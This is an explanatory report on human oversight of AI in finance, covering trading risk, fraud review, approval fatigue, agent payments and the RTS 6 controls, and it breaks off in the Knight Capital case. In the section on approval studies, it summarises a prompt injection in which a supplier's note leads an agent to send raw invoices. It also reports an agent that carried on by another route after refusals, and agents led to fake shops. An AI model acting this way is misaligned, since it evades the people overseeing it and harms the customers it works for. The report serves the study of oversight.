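# Overseeing AI in finance: single transactions, portfolios and market stability

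## Where financial risk arises and what oversight means

For decades, banks, funds and brokers have used computer programs to move money and trade shares. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), including models that learn from data and, more recently, AI agents. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions to pursue a goal without needing approval for each one. Oversight means the ways people keep these systems within limits, from checks before an action to the power to stop a system that is already running.

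An action that is harmless alone can cause harm in combination with others, so it matters which level an overseer examines. Transaction-level risk arises from a single payment or order, which may have the wrong amount or price or be fraudulent. Portfolio-level risk arises from the combined positions of a firm or fund. System-level risk is the risk that many firms' combined actions disrupt a market or the wider financial system.

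### One sale at three levels

A hypothetical fund holds £10 million of shares, with £3 million in banks, £2 million in a supermarket chain and the rest in other industries. Its own rules cap any one industry at 35% of the fund. When investors ask to withdraw £2 million, the fund's AI system raises the cash by selling the whole supermarket holding, 400,000 shares at about £5 each, because those shares are the easiest to sell.

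The order passes every check. The fund owns the shares, the price is close to that of the last trade, and the size is below the firm's cap on a single order. But once the fund pays the £2 million to investors, it is worth £8 million, and its £3 million in banks makes up 37.5% of the total, up from 30%. This puts the fund over its own limit, although the system has not bought any bank shares.

In the same minute, forty funds at other firms sell the same number of shares in the same supermarket. Each has a reason that would satisfy its own risk department. Nobody at the first fund knows about these sales until the price starts to fall.

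| Level | What can go wrong | How fast | What an overseer can see | Who has power to act | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Wrong amount, wrong price, fraud | Milliseconds for an order, seconds for an instant payment | The order or payment and the account behind it | The firm, its broker or bank, the exchange | Sometimes. An exchange may cancel an obvious error; money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover |
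| Portfolio | Too much in one industry, too much borrowing | One trade, or a drift over months | All of the firm's own positions, none of its rivals' | The fund's manager and risk staff | Usually, by trading again, at a cost |
| System | Sellers swamp buyers, and the price fall forces others to sell | Seconds to days | Exchanges see their own markets; regulators see more, often later | Exchanges, regulators, central banks | Rarely. Prices may recover, but whoever sold at the bottom keeps the loss |

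In the table, the people closest to the action see the least of what is happening around it. The trader at the fund could stop the sale in time but cannot see the other forty, while a regulator could eventually piece together all forty-one, but only after they are over. This matters more as firms hand more decisions to machines. *The Mills Review*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, describes risk as shifting from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them.

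### Order books and liquidity

Forty-one sales differ so much from one because of how exchanges match sellers with buyers. Most large exchanges run an order book, a live list of standing offers to buy and sell. An offer to buy, called a bid, specifies a price and a number of shares. The exchange ranks bids from the highest price down and typically puts the earlier bid first when two prices are equal. Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the first bid on the list, then the next, until the whole order is filled.

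Suppose the order book for the supermarket's shares holds bids for 300,000 shares at £5.00, another 300,000 at £4.99, and 2.4 million more at prices from £4.98 down to £4.60. The fund sells 300,000 shares at £5.00 and its last 100,000 at £4.99. It receives £1,999,000, which is £1,000 less than if every share had sold at £5.00, so no sensible check on a single order would flag the sale.

The forty-one funds want to sell 16.4 million shares, and the order book has buyers for 3 million. If the funds all sell at once, they use up every bid down to £4.60, a fall of 8%, and still have 13.4 million shares left. The price of those shares depends on which buyers turn up next and how frightened they are. To avoid this, large sellers usually split a big order into small pieces and sell them over time. That works well for one seller, but much less well when forty others are doing the same in the same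 book.

The market ran out of liquidity, which is the ability of traders to buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity depends on other people's willingness to trade, so it can disappear just when traders most want it. For example, bidders who see a price dropping can cancel their bids.

A bank or fund is also called liquid when it can pay out cash on demand. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the stability of the UK financial system, raised concerns relevant to both kinds of liquidity. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee warned that widespread autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even where each system operates according to its intended objectives. The supermarket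 sale is an example of this, since none of the forty-one systems has malfunctioned.

### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

A trading algorithm is a program that decides the timing, price or size of orders, using fixed rules or a learned model. A rule-based algorithm might sell 20,000 supermarket shares every three seconds and stop if the price drops below £4.90. Anyone who can read the rule knows what the program will do next, but not how the market will respond.

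With a learned model, nobody writes the rule. Developers choose a goal and some data, and training finds the behaviour that scores best. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the standard goal, as Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, set it out, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, meaning the system's way of choosing an action in each situation. R<sub>t</sub> is the reward at time t, and γ is a discount factor, which is below one when later rewards are to count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total. In trading, the reward is often the return divided by the volatility (how much prices are jumping about):

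$$R_t = \frac{r_t}{\sigma_t}$$

A 1% gain then scores 0.5 when volatility is 2% and 0.25 when it is 4%. The aim is a system that reduces its holdings when volatility rises. This is prudent for one fund, but if many funds sell at the same time, they can make prices fall further.

Neither formula has a term for the share of the fund in banks or for the forty other sellers, so the system is not designed to account for either. A developer could add a penalty for the bank share, but accounting for the other sellers is much harder because the fund has no data on what they are about to do.

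Older trading programs follow instructions, while an AI agent is given a goal and chooses how to meet it. Aldridge and colleagues contrast a classical trading system, which executes a predetermined strategy, with a generative model, which might write an investment report when prompted, and an agentic system, which would monitor markets continuously, adapt its strategy, coordinate with other agents and maintain its own risk controls to meet objectives set by human managers. In the running example, a person tells the rule-based program to sell 400,000 supermarket shares. If the person instead tells an agent to raise £2 million by noon and the agent picks the supermarket shares, then the agent has made the choice that pushes the fund over its limit.

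Agents can also change while they run. Aldridge and colleagues describe one design, FS-Reasoning Agent, in which one component handles facts such as prices and news and another handles opinion and market mood. A third component combines the two into a trade, and a fourth reviews the results and adjusts how much weight facts and opinion get in future trades. After a month of this, the system may weigh evidence quite differently from the version the firm tested, even though no one has edited its code.

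The survey deliberately excludes trading algorithms that follow a fixed strategy, though the line between these and agents is likely to be less clear in practice. An agent could choose which shares to sell and then use an ordinary algorithm to sell them. The distinction still matters when judging evidence, because a control's good record on fixed-rule algorithms doesn't show that it works on a system that chooses its own steps.

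### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who write about oversight sort it by where the human stands relative to the action.

- **Human in the loop:** an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. The supermarket order sits on a trader's screen until the trader clicks.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene or stop it. The order goes straight to the exchange, and the trader watches prices and positions with a hand near the kill switch, a function that cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones.
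- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts and nobody is watching closely enough to intervene in time. People may still have set limits beforehand, and they may read the records afterwards.

The labels fit individual decisions better than whole systems or firms. For example, a fund might require approval for any order above £1 million and let the agent trade freely below that.

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on the level: transaction, portfolio or market. A trader who approves the supermarket sale without seeing the fund's industry weights is in the loop for the order but not for the breach of the 35% limit. Even if a person approved every order at all forty-one funds, no one would be in the loop for the combined sale, because no one was asked to approve it.

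Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum, that firms probably can't expect a person to approve everything an agent does. She added that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". For trading, Breeden asks whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

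### How much autonomy firms grant

The best recent figures for the UK come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported 75% for 2024 and 58% for 2022, although the regulators caution that changes in scope and in who responded limit the comparison.

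Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions on agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. What the agents may do varies a lot:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms | Closest form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | In the loop |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | On or out of the loop, depending on who is watching |
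| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | In the loop for those actions only |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | On the loop at most |

The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The kinds of agent also correspond only roughly to the forms of oversight, since "within predefined rules" describes what the agent may do, not whether anyone is monitoring it.

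Few firms expected to use agents for the most sensitive decisions. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected to let agents carry out trades, start payments or approve decisions about customers. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types.

Two per cent of the 105 firms is only about two firms, and 9% is only nine or ten. The answers are self-reported, and the percentages count firms rather than money, so a large bank counts the same as a small insurer. The figures also don't measure how much trading is automated, since an ordinary trading algorithm can send thousands of orders without being an AI agent in this sense.

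Banking Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. Different samples may explain part of the gap, but different definitions of autonomy probably explain more. An agent acting within fixed rules has some autonomy but not broad autonomy, and 46% of the UK firms had such agents.

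Reports on trading itself mostly suggest that firms are cautious. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Financial Times report of 13 November, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. A week later, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The traders may well be right, though they have a stake in the answer.

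In tests on historical data, JPMorgan had AI agents judge the state of the economy and allocate assets accordingly. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* reports that every agent beat the bank's existing rules-based framework after adjusting for risk. JPMorgan still said that the technology should complement human expertise, and warned that the results do not show that the agents would keep outperforming in live markets. It also listed crowded trades among the risks. Tests on historical data are poorly suited to revealing that risk, because the recorded prices do not move when an agent sells and no rival agents are selling at the same time.

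Some brokers also let customers bring or switch on AI agents of their own. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests* describes two such launches. In May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker, began to let AI agents make trades and credit card purchases on a customer's behalf, and in June the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let users connect an agent that can trade and pay from their accounts. A survey of what firms allow their own agents to do could easily miss these, because the customer delegates the decision. Customers also have no risk department to notice when a series of reasonable trades has left too much money in one place.

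## Human approval of single payments and orders

The most direct form of human oversight is to hold every payment until a person approves it. A large bank handles too many payments for that, so it uses a model to choose which ones a person should review. For example, the model might select a £900 payment to an account the customer has never paid before.

1. A fraud model compares the payment with the customer's habits and with past frauds, and puts the chance of fraud at 3%.
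2. The bank holds any payment that scores above 1%, so this one stops. Payments below the threshold go straight through, and nobody looks at them.
3. A reviewer opens the case and sees the amount, the age of the receiving account, the customer's device and any recent change of password. If that doesn't settle the matter, the reviewer can phone the customer.
4. The reviewer releases the payment or refuses it. The bank records the decision and later uses the outcome to retrain the model.

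An order to buy or sell shares can go through the same steps. A trader or risk officer reviews it, and the likely fault is a wrong price or size.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays when the loss it should prevent is larger than what it costs:

$$p \times L \times c > R + D$$

Here p is the probability that the payment is harmful, L is the loss if it goes through, c is the reviewer's chance of catching it, R is the cost of the reviewer's time and D is the cost of the delay. If reviewers catch 80% of frauds, checking the £900 payment saves 0.03 × £900 × 0.8, or £21.60 on average. Five minutes of a reviewer's time at £30 an hour costs £2.50, and the delay might cost another £1 in phone calls and annoyed customers, so the review is worth doing. Checking a £100 payment with the same score would save only £2.40, so the bank would do better to approve it without review.

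A threshold on the score alone is therefore crude, and a bank does better to rank payments by the probability of fraud times the amount. This ranking still doesn't account for the honest payments that reviewers sometimes refuse, or for fraudsters who will send more small payments once they learn that these get through.

For orders, the delay can cost far more than paying the reviewer. The hypothetical fund's supermarket shares were worth £2 million, so if the price falls 0.1% while the order waits, the fund loses £2,000. The price could just as easily rise, but a trader acting on news that others also have will usually lose by waiting. In the fastest markets, the price moves before anyone could read the request.

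### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank processes 10 million payments a day and 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent, which makes 1,000 frauds. Its model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments. That produces 900 real alerts and 49,995 false ones, about 50,900 in all. The chance that any given alert is real is

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{900}{900 + 49{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

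At five minutes each, the alerts take about 4,240 hours of work a day, enough to occupy roughly 600 people for seven hours each. The model lets 99.5% of honest payments through, but honest payments outnumber frauds by 9,999 to 1, so the vast majority of alerts are still false.

The bank could raise its threshold. If the stricter setting caught 70% of frauds and flagged 0.1% of honest payments, it would produce about 10,700 alerts and 890 hours of work a day, and 6.5% of the alerts would be actual fraud. The model would miss 300 frauds a day instead of 100. If each alert costs £3.50 in time and delay, and reviewers catch 80% of flagged frauds, the stricter setting saves money only if the 200 additional missed frauds would cost less than about £880 each on average.

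The 0.5% is hard to check against practice because banks rarely publish false-alarm rates for their live systems. People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, but this is more a rule of thumb than a measurement. It is also a share of all alerts, while the 0.5% is a share of honest payments. In the example, 98% of the model's alerts are false.

### How well reviewers catch errors

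Automation bias and approval fatigue are two well-known reasons to doubt the 80% catch rate assumed above. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. In a fraud queue, automation bias would lead a reviewer to trust the alert and refuse the payment. Fatigue would make the reviewer more likely to release it, since someone who released every payment unread would be right 98% of the time. When an AI agent asks for permission to act, both make the reviewer more likely to approve.

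Most recent experiments concern AI agents that write software or do office work, so they fit the second case better than the first. The largest comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that repeatedly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, although some of that fall may be because testers who clicked through requests fastest were more likely to reach fifty.

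An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product on people with no stake in the code, and it doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands, which would determine the workload in a payment system. Still, if fraud reviewers caught only 13.6%, the average alert in the base-rate example would have to involve at least about £1,450, rather than about £250, to be worth reviewing.

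Effective approval also depends on what the reviewer sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

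Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
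| The same facts, arranged to state the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but they took about twice as long. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

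These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but one likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command per session. A fraud queue in which 1.8% of alerts are real is closer to Anthropic's test.

Small amounts of effort also change what reviewers do. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company emissions reports. They caught 82% of the planted errors that were mistyped numbers, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. When participants had to type in the right figure to reject a wrong one, they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A bank that requires a written reason to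 refuse a payment but only a single click to release it is likely to see fewer refusals for the same reason.

A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference in that experiment. The bonus was only 75 pence, for the top tenth of participants, so the result is weak evidence about people whose jobs depend on their decisions. Attitudes mattered more, as participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

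There is decent evidence that professionals are less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found bias in such conditions found much less of it. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the answer. This is good news for banks with trained fraud teams, but those teams work through alerts every day, which short experiments don't reproduce.

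Reports from daily use suggest that people look for ways around approval requests over time. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. One said the agent carried on by another route after several refusals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do.

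Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly watch a machine lose, over time, the skill and attention they need to correct it. They recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of reviewers, training to recognise fatigue and regular practice of the underlying work. This is a position paper that draws on research in other fields, so its claim about agents is more a plausible forecast than a finding.

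Firms can measure the problem in their own staff. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions "reliance drills", which test whether an organisation's employees depend too heavily on an AI system. A bank could add known frauds to the queue and count how many its reviewers stop. That would give it a measured value for c, which it already needs to decide which payments to review.

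### Whether adding a person repairs the system

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that policymakers often add a person to an automated decision without asking what the person can do there. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm lacks judgement, add a human who has it, and expect the strengths of both, but the combination has problems of its own. In the fraud example, the model produces more alerts than any reasonable number of people could read carefully, so the bank has to deal with tired reviewers as well as the model's errors.

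They propose regulating the whole arrangement of people and machines. For a payment queue, that would mean rules on workload, screen design, training and time per case, as well as required human approval. Some law has moved in this direction. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and lists automation bias as something overseers must watch for.

Defenders of human approval can reply that it does more than catch errors. Crootof and colleagues list accountability, friction and resilience among the roles a human might play. A named approver had the duty and the power to refuse, so the firm cannot simply blame its software. This is a benefit only if the approver had a fair chance to notice the problem. Otherwise, the approval mostly determines who gets blamed. People do click past warnings, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022.

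The case for human approval is stronger for rare errors that nobody can reverse. If a £5 million transfer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and a reviewer would catch only one such error in five, the review still saves £1,000 on average, far more than half an hour of two people's time costs. Reviewers also see few such payments, so they are less tired and have time to phone the recipient. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans, which are rarer and more important, more closely, though they may also reject a plan because they dislike it. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes, despite its results for routine ones.

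Human approval works best on a small number of large, irreversible payments. If a bank also sends its reviewers thousands of trivial payments, they become worse at reviewing the large ones.

### Payments by AI agents

When an AI agent spends a customer's money, the customer has to review the payment, usually without training. Existing payment law is built around a customer who is present. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. The provider must generally check at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* adds that the customer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. If an agent picks a shop and a price while the customer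 is asleep, the customer knows neither. It is also unclear whether the check should cover the customer's identity or the agent's authority.

The law leaves some room for consent in advance. According to the law firm Ashurst, the EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer and provider may agree on the form of consent. UK banks already run a simple version called sweeping, in which a customer lets a service move spare cash between their own accounts automatically. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, wants to create a right of access that would support wider use of such variable recurring payments. An AI agent, unlike sweeping, may also choose whom to pay and why.

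Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that advance consent has to take the form of limits that software can enforce. A café owner who lets an agent pay suppliers might set these:

| Limit | The café's setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £500 per payment and £4,000 a month | One huge payment, or many small ones |
| Payee | Suppliers on the owner's list | Money sent to a stranger |
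| Duration | 90 days, then the owner must renew | A permission that everyone has forgotten |
| Fresh confirmation | Any new supplier or changed bank details | Fake invoices |
| Revocation | One button that stops all payments | An agent that keeps making mistakes |

The monthly limit matters because an agent could otherwise make twenty payments of £499, each within the single-payment limit. These limits cap the damage from a bad decision but don't improve the agent's decisions, so it could still pay £400 for coffee that never arrives.

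The owner also has to decide when the agent must ask for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reasons for caution about letting people write these rules themselves. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve or reject each action. A second saw only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

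People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who had to approve each action and 54% for people with the automated reviewer. This was mainly because they set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", including 31 of the 35 about money, and then often said yes when the agent asked. When shown an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, 61% of them approved it, compared with 32% of people who had to approve each action. For $12 of travel insurance, the figures were 61% and 35%.

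No real money was at stake, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Perhaps people who had already written a rule felt protected and relaxed. Whatever the cause, "ask me first" is a weak spending limit if the person usually agrees, and a firm cap or a "never" rule would limit spending more.

The research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK bank customers in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Across several financial tasks, 36% said they would use an AI that only makes recommendations, 30% one that asks permission each time and 20% one that acts by itself within preset goals. For moving money between accounts, the figures were 24%, 21% and 16%. For that task, an AI that asks permission each time was only slightly more popular than one that acts by itself, and most people wanted neither.

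### Who bears a wrong payment

If a thief breaks into an account and sends money to themselves, the payment is unauthorised, and the provider generally has to refund it. An agent creates harder cases, in which the customer gave it permission to make payments, but not that particular payment. Ashfords gives examples in which an agent picks a fraudulent shop because of manipulated web content, pays a genuine invoice twice, or interprets an instruction differently after a model update. Each of these payments could pass every technical check. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons says the core issue is deciding when a payment exceeds the authority the payer gave.

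Few customers will trust an agent with much money if they bear every loss that falls within its technical permissions, but providers that bear every loss that surprises a customer will have to charge for that risk or refuse to offer the service. Ashfords expects who bears a loss to depend on how clear the permissions were, what safeguards existed and how each party behaved. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that regulated firms that start payments for customers would remain responsible for what their systems do.

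RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that new EU rules would treat a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters as unauthorised and make the provider fully liable. Providers would also have to offer spending limits and freeze suspicious incoming payments. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the Parliament's economic committee approved the deal on 5 May 2026. It is less clear how the liability rule would apply if a fraudster plants false reviews that lead an AI agent to a fake shop, because the agent still starts the payment with real permission.

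Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the UK's FCA would consider whether payments by agents need new regulation. In July the Treasury opened a consultation, which according to Ashfords covered whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for these payments. The consultation closed on 6 October (Simmons & Simmons, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*, 2026).

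Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* reports on an early 2026 survey of 100 senior finance, payments and risk leaders at UK online retailers. Of these, 72% were preparing or planning for purchases by AI agents, but they did not agree on who would be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* puts the share with high confidence in liability frameworks at 41%. It also reports that all four global card schemes have launched frameworks for agent payments, so retailers may have to choose between competing systems before a common standard exists.

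Whichever rule applies, someone will have to work out afterwards what the agent was allowed to do. Ashfords advises providers to keep records of the user's instruction, the permissions in force at the time, the information the agent relied on and why it did or did not ask for confirmation. If the café's agent pays the same invoice twice, those records could show whether the owner gave a careless instruction, the supplier sent a confusing update or the agent misread a clear instruction or update.

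## Human supervision of a running trading system

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one, so trading firms mostly keep humans on the loop. They have supervised ordinary trading algorithms this way for years, and nearly all the public evidence is about these algorithms.

The main European rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which governs how investment firms organise their algorithmic trading. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

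### From testing to live trading

Article 5, in the FCA's published text of the regulation, requires a firm to set out clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially updates one. A typical algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Developers run it in a simulated market, including some very bad days, and check that it communicates properly with the exchange's systems.
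2. A named person signs off the release.
3. The firm lets it make a few small trades in the live market, and staff go through each one.
4. The firm raises its limits in stages while traders and risk staff watch.
5. When an alert appears, the trader investigates, and either clears it, passes it up or stops the algorithm.
6. After an incident, staff establish the cause, repair it and test again before restarting.

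The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It found that firms released algorithms slowly and scrutinised pilot trades heavily. Many fully reviewed an algorithm before using it in a new market, even if it had run elsewhere for years. The quality of simulation varied more. Some firms chose past periods of market stress and added new ones as they happened, while others tested too narrow a range of conditions or had no written procedure.

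Tests on recorded prices and small pilot trades can both miss a fault that appears only at full size. As in JPMorgan's tests, recorded prices don't react to the algorithm's orders, and pilot trades are too small to move the market. Such a fault will show up on the day the firm raises the limits. A limited release does cap the damage from whatever the tests missed. An algorithm that may hold only £50,000 of shares can't lose much more than that by buying the wrong ones.

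### Who watches, and what each person sees

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor its trading in real time, and so must either the risk management function or a separate risk control function. That function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. This independence matters because a trader whose bonus depends on an algorithm has a reason to delay stopping it.

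Firms divide the work differently, but a common arrangement looks like this:

| Who | What they see | How soon | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader in charge | Orders, trades and profit for their own algorithms | As it happens | Change settings or stop the algorithm |
| Risk staff | Positions and exposure across several desks or the whole firm | As it happens | Challenge the trader, cut limits, stop trading |
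| Compliance staff | Patterns that suggest market manipulation | Often the next trading day | Question the trader, report to the exchange or regulator |
| Technology staff | Error messages, server logs and software versions | As it happens, if anyone reads them | Reverse a software change, disconnect a server |

No one in this table sees everything. The trader may notice a strange loss without knowing that someone changed the software overnight, and the engineer who changed it may not be able to see the firm's positions. Compliance works more slowly because Article 13 allows the system that looks for manipulation to produce its alerts at the start of the following trading day, or at the end of that day if part of the process is manual.

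Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. For the human response, Article 16 requires only that staff respond "in a timely manner" and that the firm have a process for acting as soon as possible. A firm could therefore meet the five-second deadline and still take twenty minutes to act on an alert.

Firms can shorten that delay by deciding in advance who acts and when. For example, a desk might require the trader to investigate any unexplained loss of £50,000, let a risk officer halve the algorithm's limits at £100,000, and require anyone present to stop the algorithm at £250,000. Without such thresholds, a junior employee may have to decide within seconds whether to switch off a senior colleague's most profitable program.

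### What a kill switch stops

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This lets it stop one faulty program and leave the others running, which makes people less reluctant to intervene.

A kill switch also has to stop new orders. For this, Article 14 requires the firm to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, a policy on when to use the kill function, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must review and test these arrangements every year.

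Stopping an algorithm partway through its trades can leave a firm exposed to losses. Suppose an algorithm buys £5 million of shares and sells £5 million of futures on the same shares (contracts to trade them at a set price on a later date), so that a fall in the market costs the firm almost nothing. If a trader stops it after it has bought all the shares but sold only £2 million of futures, the firm has £3 million of shares with no protection, and a 2% fall would cost it £60,000. Article 14 requires that a firm be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, so the firm needs a better plan for those shares than selling them all at once.

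### The cost of a slow response

The loss from a faulty algorithm depends on how fast it loses money and how long people take to stop it:

$$\text{Loss} = \ell \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}) + U$$

Here ℓ is the loss per minute while the fault continues. The four times are how long people take to notice that something is wrong, find out what, decide to intervene and make the intervention work. U is the cost of unwinding (getting rid of) the unwanted positions afterwards. The formula treats ℓ as constant, which it rarely is, but it does separate the delay into stages, which makes it clear that a faster alert reduces only the first.

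### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented case involves Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its system followed fixed rules and did not use AI. The facts come from a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router filled each customer order, known as the parent order, by sending smaller child orders to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it could send child orders without end for a customer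 order of 1,000 shares.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received orders with the reused flag, activated Power Peg and began to trade.

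Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost over $460 million.

| Stage | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Detect | Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. |
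| Diagnose | The positions appeared in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Nobody used the 97 emails. |
| Decide | Knight had no procedures for a serious incident and no clear guidance on when technology staff should disconnect a system. |
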